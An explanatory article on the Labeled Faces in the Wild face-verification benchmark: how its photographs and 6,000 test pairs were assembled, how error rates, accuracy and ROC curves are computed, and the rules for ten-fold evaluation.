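# Labeled Faces in the Wild: how its same-or-different pair test measures face verification accuracy and attack success

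## Face verification and how its errors are counted

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, which computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and their colleagues released in 2007. Its standard test consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half are matched pairs, which show the same person, and half are mismatched pairs, which show two different people. A computer system has to decide whether each pair is matched or mismatched. This task is called face verification, and a phone performs a version of it when its owner unlocks it using their face.

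Researchers use the pairs to measure accuracy and attack success. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a system judges correctly, and the best systems now score above 99.8%. Attack success is how often someone who has altered a photograph or tampered with the system gets the wrong answer they wanted. Both measures depend on comparing a similarity score with a threshold.

### From two photographs to one decision

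A modern verifier starts with a detector, a program that finds the face in a photograph and draws a box around it. The system then aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotating, shifting and scaling the picture until they sit at standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, the aligned picture measures 112 by 112 pixels and a widely used network called ArcFace turns it into 512 numbers.

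Alignment affects accuracy a good deal. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites FaceNet, a 2015 network whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% once its developers added an alignment step. On 6,000 pairs, that reduces the number of mistakes from about 68 to about 22.

The network learns to produce embeddings by training on a large collection of photographs labeled with names. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. The method works only if this separation also holds for people who were not in the training photographs.

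To compare two embeddings *x* and *y*, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the products. Dividing by their vector lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and two embeddings that point the same way score 1. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles and score 0.

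In the last step, the system declares the two photographs to be of the same person if their score is at or above a threshold, usually written τ. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses a threshold of 0.72, which its developers picked by trial on 200 pairs. That value would be no use in another system, because score scales differ. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, Grother (2026) gave the scores of several commercial algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, a strong match, since fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people score that high on it. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562 but failed to match them, since one in 500 comparisons of different people scores that high on it. A third algorithm, from 2024, gave 6,803.72. A score can therefore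 be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same system gives to pairs of different people. Grother stresses that where to put the threshold is a policy decision for the system's owner.

### One-to-one and one-to-many

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, while identification is a one-to-many search in which the system decides which person in a gallery of known people, if any, a new photograph shows. Identification is called closed-set when the person is certain to be in the gallery and open-set when they may not be. Both tasks can use the same embeddings. In the experiments of *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), identification means ranking the whole gallery by cosine similarity to the new photograph, and verification means comparing one pair's score with a threshold.

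A search gives a system many more chances to make an error than a single comparison does. Grother describes searches of a gallery of 12 million people. If such a search amounted to 12 million separate comparisons, a system that wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of different people would return about 12 wrong people per search. LFW's standard test doesn't involve a gallery, so a high score on it doesn't show how well the same system would search a police database.

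The term "face verification" can be misleading in older papers. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007), the report that introduced the collection, calls the one-to-one task "pair matching" and uses "face verification" for the search of a gallery. A later survey of results on the collection, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues), follows the modern usage, in which "face verification" means the one-to-one task.

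### False matches and false non-matches

A verifier can accept a mismatched pair or reject a matched one. Testers count the two mistakes separately, each as a share of the pairs on which it could have happened:

$$\text{FMR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{mismatched pairs scoring at or above } \tau}{\text{all mismatched pairs}}$$

$$\text{FNMR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{matched pairs scoring below } \tau}{\text{all matched pairs}}$$

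FMR is the false match rate and FNMR is the false non-match rate. Many papers use FAR (false accept rate) for FMR, and report the true accept rate, TAR = 1 − FNMR, instead of FNMR. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) explain in *Beyond ROC-AUC* that the international standard for biometric testing uses false match and false non-match rates for single comparisons, and false accept and false reject rates for a whole installed system, where a camera may also fail to capture a usable face. Papers on LFW usually report the comparison rates, whichever names they use.

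The table below uses ten invented pairs, five matched and five mismatched, in order of score.

| Score | The pair shows | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.35 | τ = 0.45 | τ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | one person | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.71 | one person | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.64 | one person | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.48 | one person | accept | accept | accept | reject (wrong) |
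| 0.41 | two people | accept (wrong) | accept (wrong) | reject | reject |
| 0.33 | one person | accept | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) |
| 0.29 | two people | accept (wrong) | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.17 | two people | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.08 | two people | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| −0.05 | two people | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| | **FMR** | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
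| | **FNMR** | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| | **Accuracy** | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

As the threshold rises, the FMR falls or stays the same, while the FNMR rises or stays the same. One pair of different people scores higher (0.41) than one matched pair (0.33), so no threshold gets all ten pairs right, and only a better network could fix that.

The right compromise depends on the use. Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher, suggests in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* that a phone might let in a random stranger once in 10,000 attempts and refuse its owner once in 100,000. He adds that the same false match rate could cause many disruptions a day at a busy airport. Operators therefore tend to choose the FMR they can tolerate first, then set the lowest threshold that achieves it. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) call the result an operating point in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. They write,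 for example, FNMR@FMR=10⁻⁶ for the share of matched pairs that a system rejects when it accepts one mismatched pair in a million.

Attackers try to cause the same two errors deliberately. In impersonation, the attacker tries to push the score of a pair of different people above the threshold so that the system accepts it. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised by pushing the score of a matched pair below the threshold.

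### What accuracy weighs

Suppose a test has *M* matched and *N* mismatched pairs. The system gets *M*(1 − FNMR) of the former right and *N*(1 − FMR) of the latter, so that

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{M(1-\text{FNMR}) + N(1-\text{FMR})}{M+N}$$

LFW has as many matched pairs as mismatched ones. With *M* = *N* the formula shrinks to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{FMR}+\text{FNMR}}{2}$$

Accuracy on LFW is thus one minus the plain average of the two error rates. In the table, the thresholds 0.25, 0.35 and 0.60 all give 80% accuracy, although the first accepts two out of five pairs of different people as matches and the last accepts none.

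In biometrics, the average of the two error rates is called the half total error rate. Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004), in *A Statistical Significance Test for Person Authentication*, derive it from a more general formula that weights the two kinds of error, by assuming that both are equally serious and that impostors make half of all attempts. Neither assumption fits a phone or a border gate very well. But having equal numbers of same and different pairs does keep LFW accuracy from being inflated by a program that favors the more common answer. Bengio and Mariéthoz discuss a face and voice test with up to 112,000 impostor attempts and only 400 genuine ones. A program that rejected everybody would be 99.6% accurate on that test, despite a half total error rate of 50%, but only 50% accurate on LFW.

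Even at high accuracy, the same score can result from very different false match and false non-match rates. A system with 99.8% accuracy on the 6,000 pairs has made 12 mistakes. If all 12 were false matches, it accepted one in 250 mismatched pairs, which would be alarming in a lock. If all 12 were false non-matches, it accepted no mismatched pairs and rejected one in 250 matched pairs.

### Curves that cover every threshold

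Accuracy is measured at a single threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds by plotting the TAR against the FMR as the threshold moves from high to low. For the ten pairs above, the curve rises to a TAR of 80% while the FMR is still zero, stays level until the FMR reaches 20%, and then rises to 100%. A perfect system's curve would reach a TAR of 100% at an FMR of zero. The related detection error tradeoff curve plots the FNMR against the FMR on stretched scales, which make very small rates readable.

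Two numbers are commonly used to summarize the curve. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. In the table, it is 20%, at τ = 0.35. The area under the ROC curve is the average TAR over all false match rates from 0 to 1, and it equals the probability that a random matched pair scores higher than a random mismatched pair. The table allows 25 such comparisons, and the matched pair scores higher in 24 of them, so the area is 0.96.

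The area under the curve averages the share of matched pairs accepted over every false match rate (FMR) from zero to one. Rates above one in 1,000 make up 99.9% of that range, and hardly any security system would use most of them. Ahmed and Imtiaz showed that a system can therefore have the larger area and still do worse at a low FMR. They tested this on LFW's photographs, using a much longer list of 59,489 matched and two million mismatched pairs. FaceNet had the larger area, 0.985 against 0.979 for ArcFace, and the lower equal error rate, 3.9% against 4.4%. But at an FMR of one in 1,000, ArcFace accepted 92.2% of the matched pairs and FaceNet 91.4%. Both gaps were larger than the paper's margins of error, though Ahmed and Imtiaz concede that those margins may be too narrow, since the same people recur in many pairs. The absolute figures also call for some caution, because FaceNet's equal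 error rate of 3.9% is about ten times the average error implied by its published accuracy of 99.63%.

These errors can be counted for any method that scores a pair of faces, even one without an embedding, provided the scores are fine-grained enough. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine openly available language models that accept images to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two distinct values. Only four of the others gave scores varied enough to reach an FMR of one in 1,000 on IJB-C, the easier of the study's two benchmarks.

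### Why the collection was made

By 2006 face recognition systems did well on some existing collections but still did badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers had mostly built those collections under controlled conditions, with volunteers posing under varied lighting, head angles or expressions. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that a method that handles five fixed poses may fail on arbitrary ones, and a method that handles changes in lighting may assume nothing else changes. Less strictly controlled collections still had limited variety. For example, the outdoor pictures in the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a large evaluation programme of the time, included two images of each person, one smiling and one with a neutral expression.

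Huang and colleagues used existing photographs from news articles on the web, none of them taken with face recognition in mind. They doubted that anyone could stage realistic variety by hand, since nobody knows what share of the subjects should have beards or sunglasses, or how many backgrounds should contain a car.

LFW's creators also wanted to test systems on unfamiliar people, so the original rules bar anyone in a test pair from appearing in the corresponding training pairs. A system therefore cannot prepare a model of any particular face and must learn to tell any two people apart. Huang, Mattar and colleagues, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a shorter version from 2008, gave a practical reason for preferring this to a fixed gallery: such a system could sort somebody's photograph collection by person without labelled examples of each person. Restricting the test to pairs also made recognition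 on everyday photographs considerably easier than searching a gallery, and Learned-Miller and colleagues think this is partly why so many researchers adopted it.

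## How the photographs and the pairs were assembled

LFW began as a clean-up of an older collection. In the early 2000s Tamara Berg, David Forsyth and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley gathered captioned photographs from news articles on the web. They wrote a program that analyzed the pictures and captions together and grouped the faces by person. About 77% of the labels were correct, and many photographs appeared more than once. Other researchers liked the variety of the collection, informally known as Faces in the Wild, and made their own subsets from it, although it was never meant as a test. Huang and colleagues, who included Berg, decided that this demand justified a more thorough clean-up, so they went back to the raw pictures and checked every face by hand.

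### From raw pictures to named faces

They first ran a face detector on each picture, using a version of the Viola-Jones algorithm from OpenCV, a free computer vision library. Viola-Jones slides a window across a picture at increasing sizes and tests each patch for patterns of light and dark typical of a face. An operator then checked every detection and removed those that weren't faces, along with any face they couldn't name from general knowledge or the caption.

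Huang and colleagues put a good deal of effort into removing duplicates. The raw collection held many copies of the same photograph, with slight differences in cropping, scale or compression that a person wouldn't notice but a program comparing pixels would detect. The researchers therefore counted two pictures as duplicates if both came from the same original photograph, however each had been processed. They considered keeping the duplicates, because people do come across the same picture repeatedly in advertisements and elsewhere, but removed them because some algorithms might overfit to the copies during training, learning quirks of those pictures that don't carry over to new ones. They kept pictures that different photographers had taken of a celebrity at almost the same moment from slightly different angles, so a matched pair can consist of two very similar photographs.

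The names came from the captions, which sometimes named the same person differently, as with "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara". Huang and colleagues chose the most common form of each name and put all of that person's photographs under it. The curators list the known remaining errors on the Labeled Faces in the Wild website. For example, Wang Yingfan and Yingfan Wang are the same person, so the total of 5,749 people is slightly off. A handful of the 3,000 matched pairs also show two different people.

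Finally, Huang and colleagues cropped the pictures. The detector's box usually cuts off part of the head, so they made it 2.2 times as wide and 2.2 times as high. Where the larger box ran past the edge of the photograph, they filled the gap with black. Then they resized the result to 250 by 250 pixels. If several people are visible, the face that covers the central pixel is the subject, and the others are background.

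The detector's original box takes up roughly the central 114 by 114 pixels, since 250 divided by 2.2 is about 114. Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll (2021), in *Cross-Quality LFW*, put the face region at about 112 by 112 pixels, which is also the input size of many modern networks. They caution that the real resolution may be lower, since websites had probably already resized many of the photographs.

The wide crop includes hair, clothing and background, which can help show whether two photographs are of the same person. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Kumar and colleagues asked people to judge LFW pairs. People who saw only a tight crop of each face got 97.53% of the pairs right, and those who saw only the surroundings, with the face removed, got 94.27% right. Many of the photographs show celebrities, so some participants had probably seen the people before, perhaps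 in the same clothes or with the same hairstyle. A program that crops tightly before computing an embedding gets much less of this information.

### What the detector filtered out

Huang and colleagues kept only faces that the Viola-Jones detector had found, so that developers whose software does well on LFW could put the same detector in front of it and expect the whole system to work. Faces cropped and aligned by hand might be tidier than anything a real detector produces.

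The detector also limited which kinds of photograph could enter the collection, because Huang and colleagues used a version built for frontal faces. According to Learned-Miller and colleagues, all but a small percentage of the faces in LFW are within 20 degrees of looking straight at the camera. There are also few views from above or below. Few of the pictures were taken in very poor light, probably because they are news photographs.

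The pairs include only faces that the detector found, so LFW accuracy doesn't account for a system failing to find a face, which matters in practice.

### Aligned versions

The detector roughly centers each face and brings it to about the same scale, but heads are still tilted and slightly out of position. The curators therefore offer three aligned versions of the photographs alongside the originals.

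The funneled version came first, in 2007. It uses congealing, a technique that doesn't need anyone to mark the eyes or mouth. A program takes a stack of face pictures and repeatedly shifts, rotates, stretches or skews each one so that similar features line up across the stack. Huang and colleagues learned a sequence of these adjustments from one photograph each of 800 randomly chosen people, then applied it to the whole collection. They tested the result with one of the best recognition methods of the time. Its accuracy rose from 72.45% on the original pictures to 73.33% on the funneled ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The deep funneled version, from 2012, also uses congealing, but a neural network learns which features to line up.

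Taigman, Wolf and Hassner made the third version, LFW-a, with commercial software that aligns each face by seven landmarks. The curators report that most verification algorithms do better on LFW-a and the deep funneled pictures than on the originals or the first funneled version.

The funneled and deep funneled versions were made using only LFW photographs, while the software that made LFW-a was trained on other photographs. So in their 2014 update of the rules, Huang and Learned-Miller barred LFW-a from the categories of results that allow no outside data. Several commercial developers used none of these three versions and ran their own alignment software on the original photographs. Two published accuracies can therefore be based on the same 6,000 pairs but differently prepared pictures.

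More thorough alignment can remove clues to a person's identity. If software moves the sides of every nose to the same standard positions, a narrow nose no longer looks narrow. Learned-Miller and colleagues raise this problem for methods that warp the face. Rotating, shifting or evenly scaling a picture doesn't cause it, because the face keeps its proportions.

### How many photographs each person has

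The finished collection is very uneven. Huang and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Photographs of the person | People | Photographs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,069 | 4,069 |
| 2–5 | 1,369 | 3,739 |
| 6–10 | 168 | 1,251 |
| 11–20 | 86 | 1,251 |
| 21–30 | 25 | 613 |
| 31–80 | 27 | 1,170 |
| More than 80 | 5 | 1,140 |
| **All** | **5,749** | **13,233** |

Only the 1,680 people with two or more photographs can appear in matched pairs. The other 4,069 have one photograph each, so they can appear only in mismatched pairs. The 158 people with at least ten photographs each account for about a third of the collection. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's download guide, *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)*, lists 530 photographs of George W. Bush, or one in every 25.

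### Drawing the pairs

To make the 6,000 test pairs, Huang and colleagues first assigned each person at random to one of ten sets, now usually called folds. They assigned people rather than photographs so that nobody would appear in two folds. Each fold has on average about 575 people, about 168 of whom have two or more photographs.

They then drew 300 matched pairs within each fold, as follows:

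1. Pick a person at random from those with at least two photographs, giving each of them the same chance.
2. Pick two of that person's photographs at random.
3. If the two are the same photograph, or the pair is already on the list, start again.

They also drew 300 mismatched pairs within each fold:

1. Pick two people at random from everyone in the fold. If the same person comes up twice, pick again.
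2. Pick one photograph of each person at random.
3. If the pair is already on the list, start again.

The ten folds make up View 2, the part of LFW for reporting results. Huang and colleagues used the same method to draw View 1, a separate list of pairs for developing a system, but divided the people into two sets instead of ten. Each person had a 70% chance of going into the training set and otherwise went into the test set.

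A text file named pairs.txt holds the 6,000 pairs. Its first line contains the number of folds and the number of matched pairs in each. Every other line is one pair, with the 300 matched pairs of a fold coming before its 300 mismatched ones. Huang and colleagues illustrate the two formats with these lines:

```
George_W_Bush   10   24
George_W_Bush   12   John_Kerry   8
```

The first line lists a matched pair, the 10th and 24th photographs of George W. Bush. The second lists a mismatched pair, the 12th photograph of Bush and the 8th of John Kerry. The file doesn't label pairs "same" or "different" because a matched pair's line has one name and a mismatched pair's line has two.

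The 6,000 pairs in the standard test could include 12,000 different photographs, but some photographs appear in several pairs. Knoche and colleagues counted 7,701 different photographs of 4,281 people, or 58% of the photographs and 74% of the people in the collection.

### How the sampling weights people

Choosing each person before choosing the photographs keeps the most photographed people from dominating the test. George W. Bush's 530 photographs could form 140,185 matched pairs, while someone with two photographs can form only one. If Huang and colleagues had drawn at random from all possible matched pairs, a large share of the test would have measured how well a system recognizes Bush.

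People with more photographs still get somewhat more weight, because of the rule against repeats. Each fold needs 300 matched pairs from about 168 people, or nearly two per person. Someone with two photographs can supply only one pair, so people with more photographs make up the difference. But this advantage soon levels off. Someone with 20 photographs can form 190 pairs, so their chance of appearing is almost the same as Bush's.

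The method also means that matched and mismatched pairs show somewhat different people. Everyone in a matched pair has at least two photographs, and so was probably in the news more than once. Everyone in LFW is equally likely to be chosen for a mismatched pair, so about 71% of the places in those pairs go to people with a single photograph. In roughly half of the mismatched pairs, neither person has a second photograph in LFW.

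### Why random pairs are often easy

Two people picked at random often look nothing alike. The easiest difference to count is sex. Afifi and Abdelhamed (2017), in *AFIF4*, a paper on telling men from women in photographs, counted 4,272 men and 1,477 women in LFW, which makes about 26% of the people women. They started with labels from an earlier program, added guesses based on first names, and then went through the results by hand three times to remove errors. With these numbers, the chance that two randomly drawn people differ in sex is

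$$2 \times \frac{4272}{5749} \times \frac{1477}{5749} \approx 0.38$$

About 1,150 of the 3,000 mismatched pairs should therefore show a man and a woman. A program could use only the sex of each face, identify it perfectly, and answer "same person" whenever the sexes agree. It would get every correctly labeled matched pair right, along with 38% of the mismatched ones, for an accuracy of about 69%. That is better than the 60% that Huang and colleagues measured for Eigenfaces, a standard face recognition method from 1991.

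Differences in age and ethnicity make other mismatched pairs easy in the same way. Learned-Miller and colleagues acknowledge that matched pairs can be easy too, because two randomly chosen photographs of one person are quite often very similar. They consider having many easy examples part of the nature of verification.

The two photographs in an LFW pair are usually similar in quality, so quality rarely adds much difficulty, as it would when comparing a blurred security-camera frame with a sharp passport photograph. Knoche and colleagues scored every photograph in LFW from 0 to 1, using one program that rates how clean a picture looks and another that rates how usable the face is. The scores of the two photographs in a pair differed by only 0.056 on average.

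Random pairing matches the situation where a stranger picks up a phone and tries their own face, but it is a poor model of an impostor who looks for a victim they resemble. The creators of Fine-grained LFW, a later test built from look-alikes, make this criticism on the Labeled Faces in the Wild website and judge almost all of the original mismatched pairs quite easy to tell apart.

### Who is missing

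In 2007 Huang and colleagues described LFW as having a broad range of people from different parts of the world and of different races and ethnicities. They were comparing it with BioID, a collection of 23 people, most of them white. LFW was more varied than BioID, but it was not a balanced sample of humanity, because its photographs came from the news and Huang and colleagues kept only people they could name.

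The curators now warn on the Labeled Faces in the Wild website that the collection has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities have only a very small presence or none at all. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, reports that people who later labeled the photographs by appearance judged the faces to be mostly white, male and under 60. These labels may differ from how the people pictured would describe themselves.

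A high overall score can therefore hide poor performance on a group that hardly appears. Testing the group separately doesn't help much, because too few pairs are left. If 26% of the people are women, only about 200 of the 3,000 mismatched pairs should compare one woman with another. A system that wrongly accepts one in every 100 such pairs would still have about a 13% chance of getting all 200 right, if the pairs were independent. Smaller groups have even fewer pairs, and babies have none. The curators say they didn't design LFW to have enough data for strong statistical conclusions about subgroups.

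Their warning also covers photographic conditions. Few of the images have poor lighting, extreme head angles, heavily covered faces or low resolution, although these conditions matter a great deal for recognition "in the wild".

For these reasons, the curators object to companies treating an LFW score as proof that a product is ready for use. They write that they published the collection to help researchers make progress on face verification, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They point to NIST's vendor tests as another resource for assessing such software, and note that the best way to test commercial systems is still changing quickly.

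## How a system is scored on the pairs

If developers adjust any part of a system, even just the threshold, to suit the LFW pairs they report on, its score will tend to be higher than it would be on new pairs. Huang and colleagues therefore published the photographs with rules for using the pairs.

### Development pairs and reporting pairs

View 1 is for development. Its training list has 1,100 matched and 1,100 mismatched pairs, its test list has 500 of each, and nobody appears in both lists. Developers can train and test on View 1 as often as they like, for example to compare classifiers. Once they have chosen a method, they measure its accuracy on the 6,000 pairs of View 2. Huang and colleagues ask them to use View 2 sparingly, ideally only once.

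Repeated use of the same pairs inflates scores when a developer reports the best of several results, because the best result is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, each averaging 18 mistakes per 6,000 pairs, a true accuracy of 99.70%. On any particular 6,000 pairs, some versions will do better than that by chance. If their mistakes were independent, the best of the 20 would make about 11 on average, and the developer would report 99.82%. Similar versions tend to fail on the same pairs, so the inflation is usually smaller.

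Huang and colleagues agreed that the best protection is a test set hidden from developers. For practical reasons they published the View 2 test pairs, and hoped that clear guidelines would keep people from fitting their systems to those pairs. A developer can still score 100 versions of a system on View 2 and report only the best result.

View 1 and View 2 also use many of the same photographs. The curators explain on the Labeled Faces in the Wild website that they split the people for View 1 independently of View 2's ten folds. About 70% of the people in any fold also belong to View 1's training set, though not all of them appear in that set's 2,200 pairs. Completely separate sets for training, development and testing would each have been smaller, so Huang and colleagues accepted what they expected to be a very small bias from the overlap.

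They also described how a program could exploit the reuse by storing View 1's labeled training photographs and looking up the answers when the same photographs appeared in View 2. They doubted that anyone would build such a program by accident, because memorizing faces doesn't help on View 1's test list, which shows other people. A developer who keeps whichever method does best on that list should end up with one that works on people it wasn't trained on. This argument assumes that developers use View 1 to choose their methods.

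### The ten-fold procedure

Scoring on View 2 uses a method called cross-validation, which repeats the same experiment for each of the ten folds. For each fold *i* from 1 to 10:

1. Combine the other nine folds into a training set of 5,400 pairs.
2. Use only that training set to choose all the system's final parameters, including the threshold.
3. Judge the 600 pairs of fold *i* with those parameters, and record the percentage of correct answers, *p*ᵢ.

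The developer then reports the mean of the ten percentages and its standard error, which estimates how far the mean might be off by chance:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i-\hat\mu)^2}{9}} \qquad SE = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the folds differ. The table shows a worked example for an invented system that makes 12 mistakes.

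| Fold | Mistakes in 600 pairs | Accuracy (%) | Difference from mean | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 99.50 | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0 | 100.00 | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.83 | +0.03 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 2 | 99.67 | −0.13 | 0.0178 |
| 5 | 3 | 99.50 | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 6 | 0 | 100.00 | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 7 | 1 | 99.83 | +0.03 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 1 | 99.83 | +0.03 | 0.0011 |
| 9 | 1 | 99.83 | +0.03 | 0.0011 |
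| 10 | 0 | 100.00 | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| **Mean or sum** | **12 in total** | **mean 99.80** | | **sum 0.3222** |

Dividing 0.3222 by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points. Dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 0.06. The developer would report 99.80 ± 0.06%.

The ten runs have to stay separate because the training data for one run include the test fold of another. A developer who tuned a system to do well across all ten runs would be tuning it to the test pairs. Each run therefore produces its own classifier, with its own threshold. The reported accuracy is an average over these ten slightly different classifiers, which isn't quite the same as the accuracy of a finished product with one fixed threshold.

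The standard error may also be a little too small, because any two runs share eight of their nine training folds and their results therefore aren't fully independent. Huang and colleagues still thought the standard error was useful for comparing methods, because the test folds don't overlap.

### Rules for the test pairs

A system must judge each pair as if its two photographs were the only ones in the test. Some photographs appear in several pairs, so a program that compared one photograph with photographs of five different people could pick the most similar and reject the other four, since at most one can be a match. Huang and colleagues prohibit this, along with any method that learns from the test set as a whole.

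A system also may not train on photographs of anyone in the test. The folds ensure this for LFW's own photographs, and Huang and Learned-Miller extended the rule to photographs from other sources in their 2014 update. Wu, Tian and colleagues found in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) that a popular training collection includes many of the people in LFW.

The update also bars human help with the test photographs, such as marking the eyes or straightening a face by hand. A system must answer every pair. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 2009 program whose preprocessing failed on 53 of the 6,000 pairs. Its developers counted about 85% of those pairs as correct and reported an accuracy of 85.29%. Under the rules, an unanswered pair counts as a mistake, which lowers the figure to 84.52%.

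Developers must also leave known labeling errors uncorrected, because earlier systems could not benefit from corrections. The Labeled Faces in the Wild website lists seven "matched" pairs in View 2 that show two different people, with three in fold 1, three in fold 5 and one in fold 7. A system that judged every pair correctly would therefore score only 99.5% on each of folds 1 and 5. In the invented example above, these pairs could account for seven of the 12 mistakes.

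### Six categories of training data

The original rules offered two ways of training on LFW. In image-restricted training, a developer knows only whether each training pair is matched or mismatched. In unrestricted training, they also know the names and can use them to make more pairs. Suppose the training data contain two matched pairs of George W. Bush, one of his 10th and 12th photographs and one of his 42nd and 50th. A developer who knows the names can add the 10th and 42nd photographs as another matched pair, but one who doesn't can't tell that the two original pairs show the same man. If two matched pairs share a photograph, a developer may infer that all the photographs in them show the same person, even in image-restricted training.

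Both ways assumed that developers would train only on LFW, but many wanted more data. Some used alignment software trained on other faces with hand-marked features. Others used large sets of unlabeled faces or added labeled pairs from elsewhere. The curators first separated image-restricted results that used outside data from those that didn't, and then separated out those that used it only for alignment. They didn't divide the unrestricted results this way. As people found more uses for outside data, fair comparison became harder. Several papers also described their methods as "unsupervised", a category the curators had never defined.

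The 2014 update replaced this arrangement with six categories:

| Category | Same/different labels for LFW training pairs | Names in LFW training data | Outside photographs | Outside names or same/different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | no | no | yes | no |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | yes | no | no | no |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | yes | yes | no | no |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | yes | no | yes | no |
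| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unrestricted, labeled outside data | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The categories that allow outside photographs also allow hand-marked features, such as the corners of the eyes, on training photographs. There is no image-restricted category with labeled outside data, because withholding LFW's names would hardly matter to a developer who has plenty of named faces from elsewhere and can make as many labeled pairs as they like.

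Videos of faces don't count as label-free, even if nobody has named the people in them, because a program can produce matched pairs by following one face from frame to frame. General-purpose image descriptors don't count as outside data, provided they weren't developed for faces. If a paper doesn't make clear what data its system used, the curators may ask its authors, leave the result out, or list it in the most permissive category. A result in the last row of the table may therefore be there only because its training data were unclear.

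The categories help separate the effect of a better method from the effect of more data. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 2013 paper that reported 93.18% accuracy with label-free outside data and 95.17% after training on 99,773 labeled photographs of 2,995 people. They also support studying methods that use little data because such methods may carry over to problems where nobody has millions of labeled examples. They add that many methods, including some very simple ones, would eventually reach the best possible accuracy with unlimited data, so it's informative to see how quickly each one improves as data is added.

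### Why the unsupervised category has no accuracy

In the unsupervised category, a developer may not use any information about which pairs match. They can still write a function that measures how different two photographs are, for example by comparing how much of each color they contain. But they need a threshold to turn that measurement into a decision, and there is no principled way to choose one without labels.

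Huang and Learned-Miller do not allow an unsupervised method to set its threshold so that half the training pairs count as matched, because this relies on knowing that half of them do match. They also disagree with some researchers who had argued that a method should still count as unsupervised if it uses labels only to fit the threshold.

Some evaluations use the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy because it needs no threshold. An area of 0.95 doesn't mean that the system gets 95% of pairs right.

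### How developers use the pairs now

Modern networks normally belong in the last category, and most of their training doesn't involve LFW. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) scored 24 pretrained networks on LFW under that category. Some had been trained on Glint360K, which has 17 million photographs of 360,000 people, according to Wu and colleagues. With such a network, the nine training folds are used only to choose the threshold.

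Earlier systems made more use of LFW's own pairs. Facebook's DeepFace, presented in 2014, trained on about four million photographs from outside LFW. According to Learned-Miller and colleagues, one part of the system then made two passes over LFW training pairs.

A single threshold chosen from 5,400 pairs can't overfit much, so the ten thresholds should usually be close together. But cross-validation now covers only the choice of threshold. Developers make many other choices while building a network, and the ten-fold procedure doesn't prevent overfitting if they use LFW scores to make them. Wu and colleagues, for example, retrained six face recognition methods and kept the versions that scored best on LFW and two other test sets during training. View 1 was meant for choices like this, though using test scores instead matters less in their case because they weren't trying to rank the methods.

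### Checking a widely used script

Many developers don't write their own scoring code. Copies of one program have spread through several face recognition projects, and Sandberg (2016), in *verification.py*, provides the core of it. The program scales every embedding to length one and computes the squared distance between the two embeddings in each pair. For embeddings of length one, this is another way of writing cosine similarity:

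$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,s(x,y)$$

A similarity of 1 becomes a distance of 0, and a similarity of −1 becomes a distance of 4. The program accepts a pair when the distance is below the threshold, so a smaller threshold is stricter.

The program cuts the list of pairs into ten consecutive blocks, without shuffling. These are the official folds if the list contains all 6,000 pairs in their original order. Following the benchmark's rules, the program chooses a threshold for each block using only the other nine. It tries 400 thresholds, from 0 to 3.99, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on those nine blocks, or the smallest if several tie. It then applies that threshold to the block it left out.

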